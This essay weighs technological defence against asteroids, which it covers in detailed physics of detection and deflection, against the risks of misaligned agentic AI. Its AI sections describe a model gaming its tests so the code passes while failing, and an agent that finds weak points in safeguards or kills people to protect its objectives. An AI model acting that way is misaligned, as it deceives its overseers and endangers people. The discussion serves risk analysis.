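# Whether technology can protect humanity from existential threats: asteroids compared with agentic AI

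## Existential threats, natural hazards and agentic AI

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes the worst outcomes as those that either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war would not qualify if humanity could eventually recover, however many people it killed.

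Bostrom thought that a very large comet or asteroid was probably the only serious existential threat until the middle of the twentieth century, and that nobody could have done anything about it. Since then, astronomers have found most of the large asteroids that pass near Earth, and in 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft shifted the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing into it. People have also created new dangers, including artificial intelligence (AI). Asteroid defence seems to show that technology can manage threats to human survival, but whether this applies to AI depends on what kind of threat AI is.

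Asteroids and volcanic eruptions are natural hazards, meaning dangers from processes without goals. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) define a natural risk as one that starts outside human control, and treat every other risk as in some sense human-made, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

Agentic AI systems plan and carry out many steps by themselves to reach a goal. For example, the owner of a small online shop might ask a coding agent to fix a checkout page that sometimes charges customers twice. The agent works without anyone approving its steps. It reads the shop's program, reproduces the fault, changes some code, and runs the tests. When it finds that the change broke something else, it tries again, then leaves a note on what it did.

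The language models behind chatbots first learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of human text. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that such a system is not inherently an agent. By November 2025, in the interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he thought the models had become more like agents again. Developers had added reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A "goal" in this sense requires no feelings. A chess program trained this way captures pieces and protects its king because those moves led to wins. Ord thinks today's AI systems probably have no conscious experience.

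An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Ord's everyday example is a model that can see the tests its program has to pass, and so writes a program that does nothing except pass them. In the shop, the program would pass its tests and customers would still pay twice. He describes two ways this can happen. A system may learn something that only resembles the intended goal, as in an old and probably invented story about a tank detector that had learned to tell cloudy photographs from sunny ones. Or it may learn exactly the goal its makers set, but that goal was too simple. The standard thought experiment is a factory AI told to make paperclips, but not when to stop or what to leave alone.

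### Risks that build up and risks run once

A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a given condition, such as living without asteroid defences, while a step risk occurs once, in the transition from one condition to another. The distinction appears to originate with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The entry uses asteroids as its example of a state risk because, without deflection, one of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. If the chance in any one year is a small number *r*, the chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*, which is close to *r* × *T* when that product is small.

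The first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, was almost purely a step risk. Bostrom recounts that some people at the time worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Any danger was confined to the moment of the test, and waiting another year would not have increased it. Building the first superhuman AI is perhaps the clearest step risk still ahead.

The difference matters for timing. A state risk is a reason to hurry, because every year of delay adds exposure. With a step risk, delay helps if people use the time to make the step safer, but otherwise it may do nothing or even harm. Bostrom has given reasons both for delay and for haste. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book, reports that he judged the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, and so found fast progress in computer hardware largely undesirable. Bostrom (2026),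 in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. That paper takes the standpoint of people who already exist. They will all die without some great advance in medicine, so waiting is a large state risk for them.

AI also poses a continuing risk, in addition to the step risk of creating the first superhuman system. Other companies and countries would then build their own, and humanity would be exposed to danger in every year that such systems operated.

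### How large the risks are

Ord estimated these risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020) and discussed them in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in a million from asteroids and comets, about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together, and 1 in 10 from AI that is not aligned with humanity. On these figures, unaligned AI is about a thousand times as likely to cause such a catastrophe as all natural causes together.

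The three numbers rest on very different evidence. The estimate for asteroids is based on counts. An asteroid 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, strikes in roughly one century out of 1.5 million. Ord puts the chance for the coming century at no more than a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the paths of the known asteroids of this size and none is due to hit Earth. His 1 in a million is much higher because it also covers other objects, including large comets, which are harder to spot and deflect. The estimate for all natural risks relies on the fact that humanity has already survived them for about 2,000 centuries.

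There are no counts from which to estimate the risk from AI, so Ord multiplies two judgements: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. This treats AI as a step risk, whose probability is the chance that the step happens times the chance that it goes badly.

Ord acknowledges that all of these estimates are subjective. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning in the book not to take the numbers as "completely objective"; they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. Bostrom had argued earlier that subjective estimates are the best available. A danger counts as a risk if people cannot rule it out with what they know, even if it later proves impossible, as the ignition of the atmosphere did. That is a fair defence of giving numbers, but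 it does not make a 1 in 10 estimate for AI as solid as an asteroid impact rate.

In February 2024 Ord reviewed his estimates and found that none had changed much. For AI he saw many changes, some good and some bad, and "no clear direction for the overall risk". In November 2025 he called the case for AI risk less speculative than when he wrote the book, though he added that some bright people in the field still consider it overblown. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI is 2038. He means systems that could take over the world if they had that aim, and that at least double the pace of science. That date implies much better than even odds that such systems arrive within the century, so unless humanity's chances of avoiding catastrophe have improved, his old calculation should now give a risk above 1 in 10. However, that calculation used a slightly different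 definition of the AI, and Ord himself would not put much weight on a factor of less than two.

His figures also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. He puts the total risk from all causes at 1 in 6, but at about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly keeps ignoring the dangers. The 1 in 10 for AI is therefore an estimate of the risk that remains after some defence.

### Three places to stop a threat

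There are three points at which people can intervene. They can prevent the threat from striking, stop it once it is under way, or survive it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these prevention, response and resilience, and express the risk of extinction as a product:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that a threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe goes on to kill everyone. Halving any one of the three halves the risk of extinction, so it makes sense to ask which is cheapest to halve. But each factor gets harder to reduce as the easy gains run out, so a large budget should usually be split among all three.

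Asteroids are an exception. Finding and deflecting one is prevention, because no damage has yet occurred. Once a large asteroid has hit, its effects are global almost at once, so *g* is close to 1 and a response can do little. Survival then depends on resilience, chiefly a food supply that could last through years when dust in the atmosphere keeps crops from growing.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives differently. They class its origin as "unseen", meaning that the few people who set it off do not know about the danger. Leaders of the top AI companies have since signed a public statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction, so "accident", which in the same scheme means a harm that people foresaw but did not intend, now fits better. Their other label for this scenario, "agency risk", still fits well.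 It means that somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Such an actor can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them, which makes the last layer of defence weaker than it would be against the dust from an asteroid impact. For example, survivors might need to hide a food store from an AI agent, which they would have no reason to do in an asteroid winter.

The product also leaves out the effects that the layers can have on one another, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. Travel restrictions in a pandemic slow the spread of the disease but may also slow research on a treatment.

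### When a defence is reliable

A defence is reliable if it keeps the residual risk, the risk that is left once the defence is in place, low for as long as people depend on it, and if they have good grounds for believing that it does. A simple model makes this more exact:

residual risk per century ≈ threats per year × 100 × share that gets past the defence

Suppose that a deadly asteroid arrives once every 500,000 years on average. This rate is only illustrative, and is about 300 times that of the 10-kilometre strikes in Ord's account. With no defence, the risk per century is 100 divided by 500,000, or 1 in 5,000. A defence that misses 5% of these asteroids reduces the risk to 1 in 5,000 × 0.05, or 1 in 100,000.

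The result holds only under three assumptions, all of which look reasonable for asteroids at first sight. First, the defence must not change how often threats arise, and watching for asteroids does not send more of them towards Earth. Second, the leak rate, the share of threats that get through, must stay fixed, and asteroids do not change course in response to better spacecraft. Third, the leak rate must be measurable. Bostrom stressed that trial and error is useless against a disaster that leaves no one to learn from it, but small impacts are common enough for researchers to learn something about large ones, and engineers can practise on harmless asteroids.

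If the defence in the example made threats ten times as frequent, the residual risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Raising the leak rate from 5% to 50% would have the same effect. Both changes together would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000, five times the risk with no defence. If engineers knew only that the leak rate was between 1% and 50%, the residual risk could be anything from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 10,000, so calling the defence reliable would be a guess.

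The dispute over AI is largely about whether the same assumptions hold. Safeguards that seem to work might encourage companies to build and release more powerful systems, and an agent might learn where the safeguards are weak. The researcher behind Resolution, a new AI safety nonprofit, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. The leak rate of these plans is therefore unknown, and it would have to be very low. To bring Ord's 1 in 10 down to the 1 in 10,000 he gives for nature, further defences would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 catastrophes that he still expects to get through.

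People who trust defensive technology hold that layers of technical safeguards can reduce the risk from AI to an acceptable level, much as surveys and spacecraft are doing for asteroids. Critics reply that success against asteroids is weak evidence that safeguards will work against a misaligned agent, because the agent is an opponent that can look for gaps in them. Others, including Ord, would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence until society sees a compelling case for lifting it. Some AI researchers doubt that AI poses an existential threat.

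## Asteroid detection and deflection

Astronomers can work out where a well-observed asteroid will be decades from now, and a small push given early enough will make it miss Earth. The strongest case that technology can remove a threat to human survival rests on these two facts. The work also costs little compared with defence budgets. According to Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid ‘crash-scene’*, DART cost $330 million. Hera, the European spacecraft now inspecting the asteroid DART hit, costs €360 million.

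### How surveys find asteroids

In 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and a few left scars in its atmosphere larger than Earth. Astronomy (2025) describes the impacts as a wake-up call for the US Congress, which in 1998 ordered NASA to search for near-Earth asteroids more than 1 kilometre across. An impact by an asteroid of that size could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200 of them, about 20% of the total.

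A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in one night. The stars keep their places relative to one another, so a dot that has moved between pictures may be an asteroid. Observers send its positions to the Minor Planet Center, which collects such reports worldwide, and other telescopes look for it on later nights. A computer then finds the orbit that best fits all the sightings and projects it forward, accounting for the gravity of the Sun and planets, to check whether the asteroid and Earth will collide.

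No sighting of an asteroid is exact, so many slightly different orbits fit the same data. Projected years ahead, these orbits spread into a long band of possible positions, and if Earth lies inside the band, an impact is possible. New sightings shorten the band, and in nearly every case Earth then turns out to lie outside it.

Radar can shorten the band of an asteroid's possible positions much faster. The time a radio echo takes to return gives the asteroid's distance, to within a few metres at best, and the change in the echo's frequency gives its speed towards or away from Earth, to within millimetres per second. In March 2021 two American radio telescopes observed Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres across that will pass about 32,000 kilometres above Earth's surface in April 2029. According to the *Newsletter November 2026* of the European Space Agency's Near-Earth Object Coordination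 Centre, radar and optical observations together cut the uncertainty in Apophis's position at the 2029 encounter from hundreds of kilometres to a few. The radar data also helped to rule out a possible collision in 2068.

At the beginning of December 2026, astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids. Of these, 2,221 were on the risk list described in *Newsletter December 2026* from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre. The list includes every object with any calculated chance of hitting Earth, however small. Asteroid 2026 WM3 was added at the end of November because of a possible impact in 2045, but the probability of that impact began to fall before the month ended.

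### The asteroids still missing

Surveys have found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 kilometre and about 45% of those larger than 140 metres, based on counts in NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). It lists 874 above 1 kilometre, with an estimated 50 left to find, and 11,373 above 140 metres, with about 14,000 left. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the share found in the 140-metre class at about 40% (The Washington Times, 2026). A 140-metre asteroid could destroy a city or devastate a region, but it would not threaten humanity as a whole.

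Astronomers estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered partly from how often surveys detect ones already catalogued. If almost every large asteroid a telescope detects is already known, few can be left to find. New discoveries fit this pattern. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre reports in its *Newsletter January 2026* that they are increasingly small objects and that large ones have become increasingly rare.

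Searching for the largest asteroids has provided most of the protection against them so far. According to Brucker (2026), no known asteroid larger than 1 kilometre is a current threat, so the remaining danger comes from the undiscovered 5% or so. If those are no more likely than the others to hit Earth, the search has reduced the estimated risk from asteroids this large to about a twentieth of what it was.

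The search for smaller asteroids has been slower. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of those larger than 140 metres by 2020, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. NASA missed that deadline by a wide margin. Many of these asteroids are as dark as coal, and others spend much of their time in the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes cannot observe them.

NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find near-Earth asteroids. It will detect the heat they give off after the Sun warms them, so it can find dark ones too. Comparing that heat at two infrared wavelengths gives an asteroid's temperature, and from that its size. The telescope will work about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth in the direction of the Sun, behind a sunshade that lets it look closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives September 2027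 as the planned launch date. By autumn 2026 engineers had fitted the solar arrays to the sunshade, according to NASA's *Planetary Defense News*.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that funding constraints raised the telescope's estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved its official launch date from 2026 to 2028. After launch, the telescope should need 10 to 12 years to complete the search that Congress ordered. Even if it launches early, in 2027, it would finish in the late 2030s, almost two decades after the deadline.

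The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, is a second source of new discoveries. It photographs the southern sky every few nights with a very large camera. The Watchers, a news site on natural hazards, expects Rubin and ESA's wide-angle Flyeye telescope to shrink the gaps in the catalogue significantly. At the start of December 2026, the worldwide total of discoveries for the year was still a few hundred below that of the year before.

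### The alarm over 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 at the end of December 2024, and within two months the calculated chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%. More observations then brought the estimate down to zero. In late March 2025, the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid's heat, which showed that it was roughly 60 metres across, as Hyman (2025) reported in *How we track near Earth asteroids*.

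The calculated chance of an impact often rises as data improve, even for an asteroid that will miss. Suppose the band of possible positions is 1.2 million kilometres long and Earth, which is 12,700 kilometres across, lies inside it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is about 1%. Better data might shorten the band to 400,000 kilometres with Earth still inside, which would raise the chance to about 3%. Further data might shorten it to 100,000 kilometres and leave Earth outside, which would reduce the chance to zero.

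The warning system worked for 2024 YR4, a fairly small asteroid. Astronomers found it eight years before its possible impact, published the odds while they were still rising, and ruled out an impact with Earth within months. But there was no spacecraft to send if it had been on course to hit. "We don't have [another] Dart just lying around," said Nancy Chabot, the planetary scientist who led the DART mission. She added that if something like 2024 YR4 had been heading for Earth, nobody could have deflected it at that point.

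### How a spacecraft deflects an asteroid

A kinetic impactor is a spacecraft that changes an asteroid's path by hitting it. It needs no explosives because, at DART's speed of 6.1 kilometres per second, each kilogram of spacecraft carries more than four times the energy of a kilogram of TNT.

A spacecraft that hits an asteroid pushes it in two ways. The spacecraft buries itself in the asteroid and transfers its momentum, which is its mass times its speed. The impact also throws rock back out of the crater, and the recoil pushes the asteroid further. The momentum enhancement factor, or beta, is the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. A beta of 1 means that the flying rock added nothing, and a beta of 2 means that it added as much as the spacecraft did.

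Schäfer, Malamud and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum transfer coefficient constraints for the 2024 PDC25 Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario*, give the resulting formula:

velocity change ≈ beta × spacecraft mass × impact speed / asteroid mass

DART weighed about 580 kilograms when it hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that circles a larger one called Didymos. At 6,100 metres per second, the spacecraft had a momentum of about 3.5 million kilogram-metres per second. Dimorphos gained 2.1 times that momentum (a beta of 2.1), or about 7.4 million kilogram-metres per second. Because Dimorphos has a mass of about 2.8 billion kilograms, its velocity changed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, or roughly 10 metres an hour.

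Such a small change matters because its effect grows with time. If something speeds up a body in a nearly circular orbit by 1%, the orbit becomes about 2% larger, and by Kepler's third law each lap takes about 3% longer. Slowing the body down has the opposite effect. Either way the asteroid falls further behind or moves further ahead of its old timetable on every lap. After some years the difference is

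drift ≈ 3 × velocity change × time

If Dimorphos had been orbiting the Sun alone, DART's push would have shifted it by about 2,600 kilometres after ten years. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so shifting the asteroid's path from the centre of Earth to the edge would have taken about 25 years. A real mission would need to move the asteroid somewhat farther, because Earth's gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise narrowly miss. The exact drift depends on the shape of the orbit and where along it the spacecraft strikes.

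The table applies the two formulas to DART-sized spacecraft. The 1-kilometre asteroid has the same density as Dimorphos and about 290 times its mass.

| Time between push and impact date | Velocity change needed to shift the asteroid by Earth's radius | DARTs needed, 150-metre asteroid | DARTs needed, 1-kilometre asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67 mm/s | 25 | 7,200 |
| 10 years | 6.7 mm/s | 3 | 720 |
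| 25 years | 2.7 mm/s | 1 | 290 |
| 50 years | 1.3 mm/s | 1 | 145 |

The same rule explains why astronomers need to measure orbits so precisely. If their estimate of an asteroid's speed along its path is off by 1 millimetre per second, their prediction of its position ten years later will be off by about 950 kilometres.

A single spacecraft like DART could in theory deflect an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4. If the asteroid weighed about 280 million kilograms, the impact would change its speed by about 27 millimetres per second and shift it by more than Earth's radius in three years. But the impact might also break the asteroid apart, because at that size loose pieces moving at only about 35 millimetres per second escape its gravity. Schäfer and colleagues explain that planners usually want to avoid this because a cloud of fragments on nearly the same course could extend the threat.

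### Gravity tractors and nuclear devices

Larger spacecraft help, but a 1-kilometre asteroid would still be hard to deflect. A 10-tonne impactor arriving at 10 kilometres per second, with a beta of 2, would change the asteroid's speed by about a quarter of a millimetre per second. Deflecting it 20 years before the predicted impact would take about 14 such impactors.

A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that hovers beside an asteroid for years, firing its engines to hold its place, while its own slight gravity pulls the asteroid along. A 20-tonne spacecraft hovering 200 metres from the centre of a small asteroid would change the asteroid's speed by about 1 millimetre per second each year. The asteroid's mass does not affect that figure, because the gravitational force between the two grows in proportion to it. A wider asteroid reduces the effect by keeping the spacecraft farther from its centre.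 Beside a 1-kilometre asteroid, that distance might have to be 750 metres, which makes the effect 14 times weaker. The method's advantage is control, because its effect does not depend on how the surface breaks and engineers can stop when they have done enough.

Nuclear devices offer far more energy for their weight. Space has no air to carry a blast wave, so the push would come from vaporised rock. The device would go off some distance from the asteroid, and its X-rays and neutrons would heat a thin layer of rock on the facing side. That layer would vaporise and fly off, and the recoil would push the asteroid the other way. An explosion at a distance spreads the push over a whole face, so it is less likely to shatter the asteroid than one on or below the surface.

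Suppose that a one-megaton device puts 1% of its energy into blowing off 10,000 tonnes of rock, a layer about 4 millimetres deep over the facing half of a 1-kilometre asteroid. The rock would leave at about 2.9 kilometres per second. About half of its momentum would cancel out because the curved surface would send it in different directions. The asteroid's speed would change by about 18 millimetres per second, the same change as 1,900 DART impacts would achieve, and it would drift by Earth's radius in under four years. The true figure could be much higher or lower, depending on the device, its distance from the asteroid and the rock.

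A nuclear device is the only known method with a realistic chance of deflecting a large asteroid found late. No one has tested a gravity tractor or nuclear deflection on an asteroid, and launching a nuclear weapon would carry its own dangers.

### What DART did to Dimorphos

Before DART hit it head-on, Dimorphos circled Didymos every 11 hours and 55 minutes, moving at about 17.4 centimetres per second. The impact shortened each orbit by about 33 minutes, measured to within a minute. From that change, astronomers calculated that Dimorphos had slowed by 2.7 millimetres per second, or about 1.6%, since the percentage drop in orbital period should be three times the percentage drop in speed.

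Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos became 33 minutes shorter, but some news reports apply this figure to the pair's orbit around the Sun. *Hera spacecraft gets 1st up-close look at stadium-sized hole punched in asteroid* (Lea, 2026), for example, describes the solar orbit as 33 minutes longer. The pair takes 770 days to orbit the Sun, and NASA gives the change in that period as 0.15 seconds.

Estimates of beta have changed much more than the measured velocity. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues published the first estimate, about 3.6. It depended on Dimorphos's mass, which nobody had measured, so they assumed a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre, which gave a mass of 4.3 billion kilograms. A heavier body needs a harder push to change speed by the same amount, so overestimating the mass means overestimating beta.

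Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection*, estimated Dimorphos's mass by measuring how DART had changed the pair's orbit around the Sun. They used radar and the observations of volunteers, who recorded 22 occasions between October 2022 and March 2025 when the pair blocked the light of a star. The pair's speed had changed by 11.7 ± 1.3 micrometres per second. The change in Dimorphos's speed around Didymos was about 230 times larger, because the push did not have to move both bodies. For the motion around the Sun, they found a beta of 2.0 ± 0.3. They also found that Dimorphos has a density of about 1,540 kilograms per cubic metre, which corresponds to a mass of 2.7 ± 0.4 billion kilograms, more than a third below the earlier figure.

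Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*. They adjusted a three-dimensional model of the debris until it matched images from the Hubble telescope and LICIACube, a small Italian spacecraft that flew past minutes after the impact. Adding up the momentum gave a beta of 2.13 ± 0.19 for Dimorphos. In their representative solution, debris faster than 1 metre per second made up only 4% of the ejected mass but supplied 71% of the extra push, so a bright plume is a poor guide to how well a deflection has worked.

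These lower values may not be final. Some debris escaped from Dimorphos but then hit Didymos or stayed in orbit near it. This debris pushed Dimorphos without moving the pair as a whole, so the pair's path around the Sun does not show the full push on Dimorphos. Makadia and colleagues assumed that at least 90% of the debris momentum that left Dimorphos also left the pair, and Song and colleagues found about 92%. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (Kurosawa and Takada, 2026) uses a simpler model in which the share could be as low as about 60%. With the same push on the pair, beta for Dimorphos would then be about 2.7, and its mass would also be higher.

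Hera should settle much of this by measuring the mass directly. It arrived in November 2026, and ESA published the first images on the 25th. They show that the face of Dimorphos that DART hit is now flattened, and that a crater the size of a sports stadium covers all of it. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) also reports that Dimorphos is tumbling chaotically and that hundreds of boulders orbit it and Didymos. More than 100 of the boulders are between the size of a football and a washing machine, according to KSL's *New images reveal stadium-size crater left by humanity's first planetary defense test*. The mission team does not yet know whether DART knocked them loose or they came from somewhere else, such as Didymos.

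Researchers had anticipated the tumbling. Farnham, Sunshine and colleagues (2025) tracked 104 boulders that left Dimorphos at up to 52 metres per second, as reported in *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta*. Together the boulders carried more than three times DART's momentum, most of it almost at right angles to the spacecraft's path. The researchers calculated that the recoil could tilt Dimorphos's orbit by up to a degree and disturb its rotation. A real deflection would also produce a sideways push of this kind, which planners could not fully control.

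The crater was harder to predict. In 2024 a team led by Sabina Raducan published about 250 computer simulations of the impact, each taking about a week and a half to run. Those that best matched the observations modelled Dimorphos as a weak pile of rubble, so loose that the crater would have spread until it reshaped the entire asteroid. ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024) therefore reported that Hera would probably find no crater. The team's paper, *Physical properties of asteroid Dimorphos as derived from the DART impact*, said only that Hera "may find a reshaped asteroid rather than a well-defined crater".

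The simulations were partly right. Raducan's team expected the side that DART hit to look as if something had taken a bite out of it, and Hera found that side flattened. They also expected changes all over the surface, but the boulder fields away from the crater look as they did in DART's last pictures. Michael Kueppers, Hera's mission scientist, told Reuters that the combination was surprising, according to The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*. Closer images may still change these findings. Kurosawa and Takada predict that a layer of debris at least half a metre thick covers the whole asteroid, which would leave boulders larger than about a metre only partly buried.

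### How far one test goes

DART showed that a spacecraft can find a 150-metre asteroid, hit it at 6 kilometres per second and change its orbit by an amount that telescopes can measure. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, since a method that failed half the time would pass one test half the time. But the physics strengthens the case, because a spacecraft that hits an asteroid squarely must pass on its momentum. If the asteroid stays in one piece, beta (the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brings) should therefore be about 1 or more. Even at exactly 1, DART would have changed Dimorphos's speed by 1.3 millimetres per second. Planners can design for that minimum and treat any recoil from ejected debris as a bonus.

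The next asteroid could still behave differently from Dimorphos. Schäfer and colleagues studied a fictional asteroid of about the same size, taken from an international planetary defence exercise. In the exercise, a spacecraft flies past the asteroid and measures its width to within 5 metres, yet its mass could be anything from 2 to 7 billion kilograms. For a given beta, that alone makes the velocity change uncertain by a factor of 3.5. In the team's 14 simulations, beta was lower for asteroids that were more porous and for those whose material held together more firmly. One dense, weak asteroid had a beta about three times that of a much more porous one. The team kept the risk of breaking the asteroid low by choosing an impactor of only 200 kilograms, about a third of DART's mass, but a mission with smaller impactors needs more of them.

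Decades of warning would make up for much of this uncertainty. A first spacecraft could measure the asteroid's mass before a second hit it. Astronomers could then track the new orbit, and engineers could send a third spacecraft if the push had been too weak. The asteroid would follow the same laws of motion throughout. Sending more than one spacecraft also protects against the failure of any one. If each has a 10% chance of failing, two will both fail only 1% of the time, as long as they do not share a faulty part or rely on the same wrong estimate of the asteroid's mass.

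Deflection does not work on short notice, and observers still discover some small asteroids only days or hours before they arrive. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026) lists 2026 JN4 as only the twelfth asteroid discovered before it hit Earth. Another, 2026 WZ4, was newly discovered when ESA announced that it would pass at about half the Moon's distance in December 2026. It is about as large as the roughly 20-metre asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. Against objects like these, the practical defence is to warn people to stay away from windows or leave the area.

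For larger asteroids, the most obvious gap is that no spacecraft is on standby, and funding could fix this. Chabot thinks "we could be prepared for this threat". China plans to launch its own kinetic impact test in 2027, which would provide a second result on a different asteroid.

Asteroids large enough to cause an existential catastrophe are harder to deflect. Dimorphos, the asteroid that DART moved, could at most have devastated a region. A 10-kilometre asteroid of the same density would have about 300,000 times its mass, and deflecting even a 1-kilometre one would take hundreds of DART spacecraft or an untested nuclear device. Defenders would have to rely on an untried method if one of the few large asteroids not yet catalogued were heading for Earth, or if a long-period comet appeared from the outer solar system with a year or two of warning.

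## Other natural threats and the defences against them

Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path decades ahead, and engineers have already moved one. No other large natural hazard allows both. Comets, very large volcanic eruptions, extreme solar storms and exploding stars differ widely in how much warning they give and whether anyone could stop them. Natural pandemics are a separate case because pathogens evolve in response to drugs and vaccines.

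### Long-period comets

A long-period comet takes more than 200 years to circle the Sun, and some take millions. Astronomers have seen almost all known long-period comets on only one pass, so they cannot catalogue them and check their future paths as they do with asteroids. Asteroids strike at about 20 kilometres per second on average, but according to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), a long-period comet can arrive three times as fast, with nine times the energy of an asteroid of the same mass.

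*The Demographics of Long-Period Comets* gives an average of about 150 million years between impacts by comets at least 2 kilometres across, or a chance of about 1 in 1.5 million per century. Asteroid surveys have done little to lower that probability.

*LSST* (Küppers, 2026) reports that astronomers typically find these comets a few months to a year before their closest approach to the Sun. *Planetary Defense* (Green, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) estimates that building and launching a reliable interceptor takes five to six years. It cites Siding Spring, a comet half a kilometre across that astronomers discovered only 22 months before it passed Mars in October 2014, at about a third of the distance between Earth and the Moon.

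In simulations, the Rubin Observatory raises the median warning time to between four and six years, according to Küppers. Meteor showers can also help astronomers find comets. Some comets leave a trail of dust along their orbit, and when Earth crosses the trail, the paths of the burning grains show roughly where the comet must be. Hemmelgarn, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on 17 showers whose comets are known or suspected, in *How Meteor Showers Can Guide the Search for Long Period Comets* (2024). On average, the comet would have been about 1.5 degrees from the predicted line across the sky, or three times the width of the full Moon. But only comets that return within about 4,000 years leave a dense enough trail, and the team estimates that these are about a fifth of the long-period comets that could hit Earth.

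Green and colleagues propose saving time by building the interceptor in advance. NASA's SLS rocket would carry a 40-tonne impactor to a parking place beyond the Moon, ready to leave within days. (One of the four authors works for Boeing, which builds the rocket's core stage.) ESA will soon test this kind of waiting with Comet Interceptor, a scientific probe it plans to launch in 2028 or 2029 and keep in space until a suitable comet turns up.

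Even a waiting impactor might not deflect a comet far enough. Suppose it hits a 1-kilometre-wide comet at 50 kilometres per second, with a beta of 2, one year before the comet would reach Earth. The comet weighs about 310 million tonnes, so its speed changes by about 13 millimetres per second. An asteroid's drift grows with every orbit, but the incoming comet would reach Earth before completing another one, and in a year it would drift only about 400 kilometres. Defenders would need about 16 such impactors to shift it by Earth's radius. Gas escaping from the warming comet would also alter its path unpredictably.

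Lubin and Cohen (2022), in *Don't Forget To Look Up*, argue that nuclear explosives could break up even a 10-kilometre comet found six months before impact, if enough of the energy goes into pushing the fragments apart. No one has tested the method. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, judged that an adequate defence against these comets was probably "well beyond the current economic capability of our civilization".

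### Very large eruptions

The worst effect of a very large eruption would be hunger. Sulphur gas rises into the stratosphere and forms droplets that block sunlight for months or years, so the weather turns colder and drier and harvests fail.

Estimates of how often volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen vary widely. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists one estimate of every 1.1 million years, published in 2004, and another of every 17,000 years, published in 2018. The later estimate implies a chance of about 1 in 170 per century. Lara Mani, a researcher on global risk, told the University of Cambridge that ice cores suggest a 1 in 6 chance of an eruption a tenth as large in the next hundred years.

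The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out humanity. More recent evidence suggests the disaster was milder, because people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

Rising magma cracks rock, makes the ground swell and releases gas. Instruments can often detect these signs days or months before an eruption, but the signs do not reliably indicate its size. A warning lets people leave the area but cannot protect the next year's harvest.

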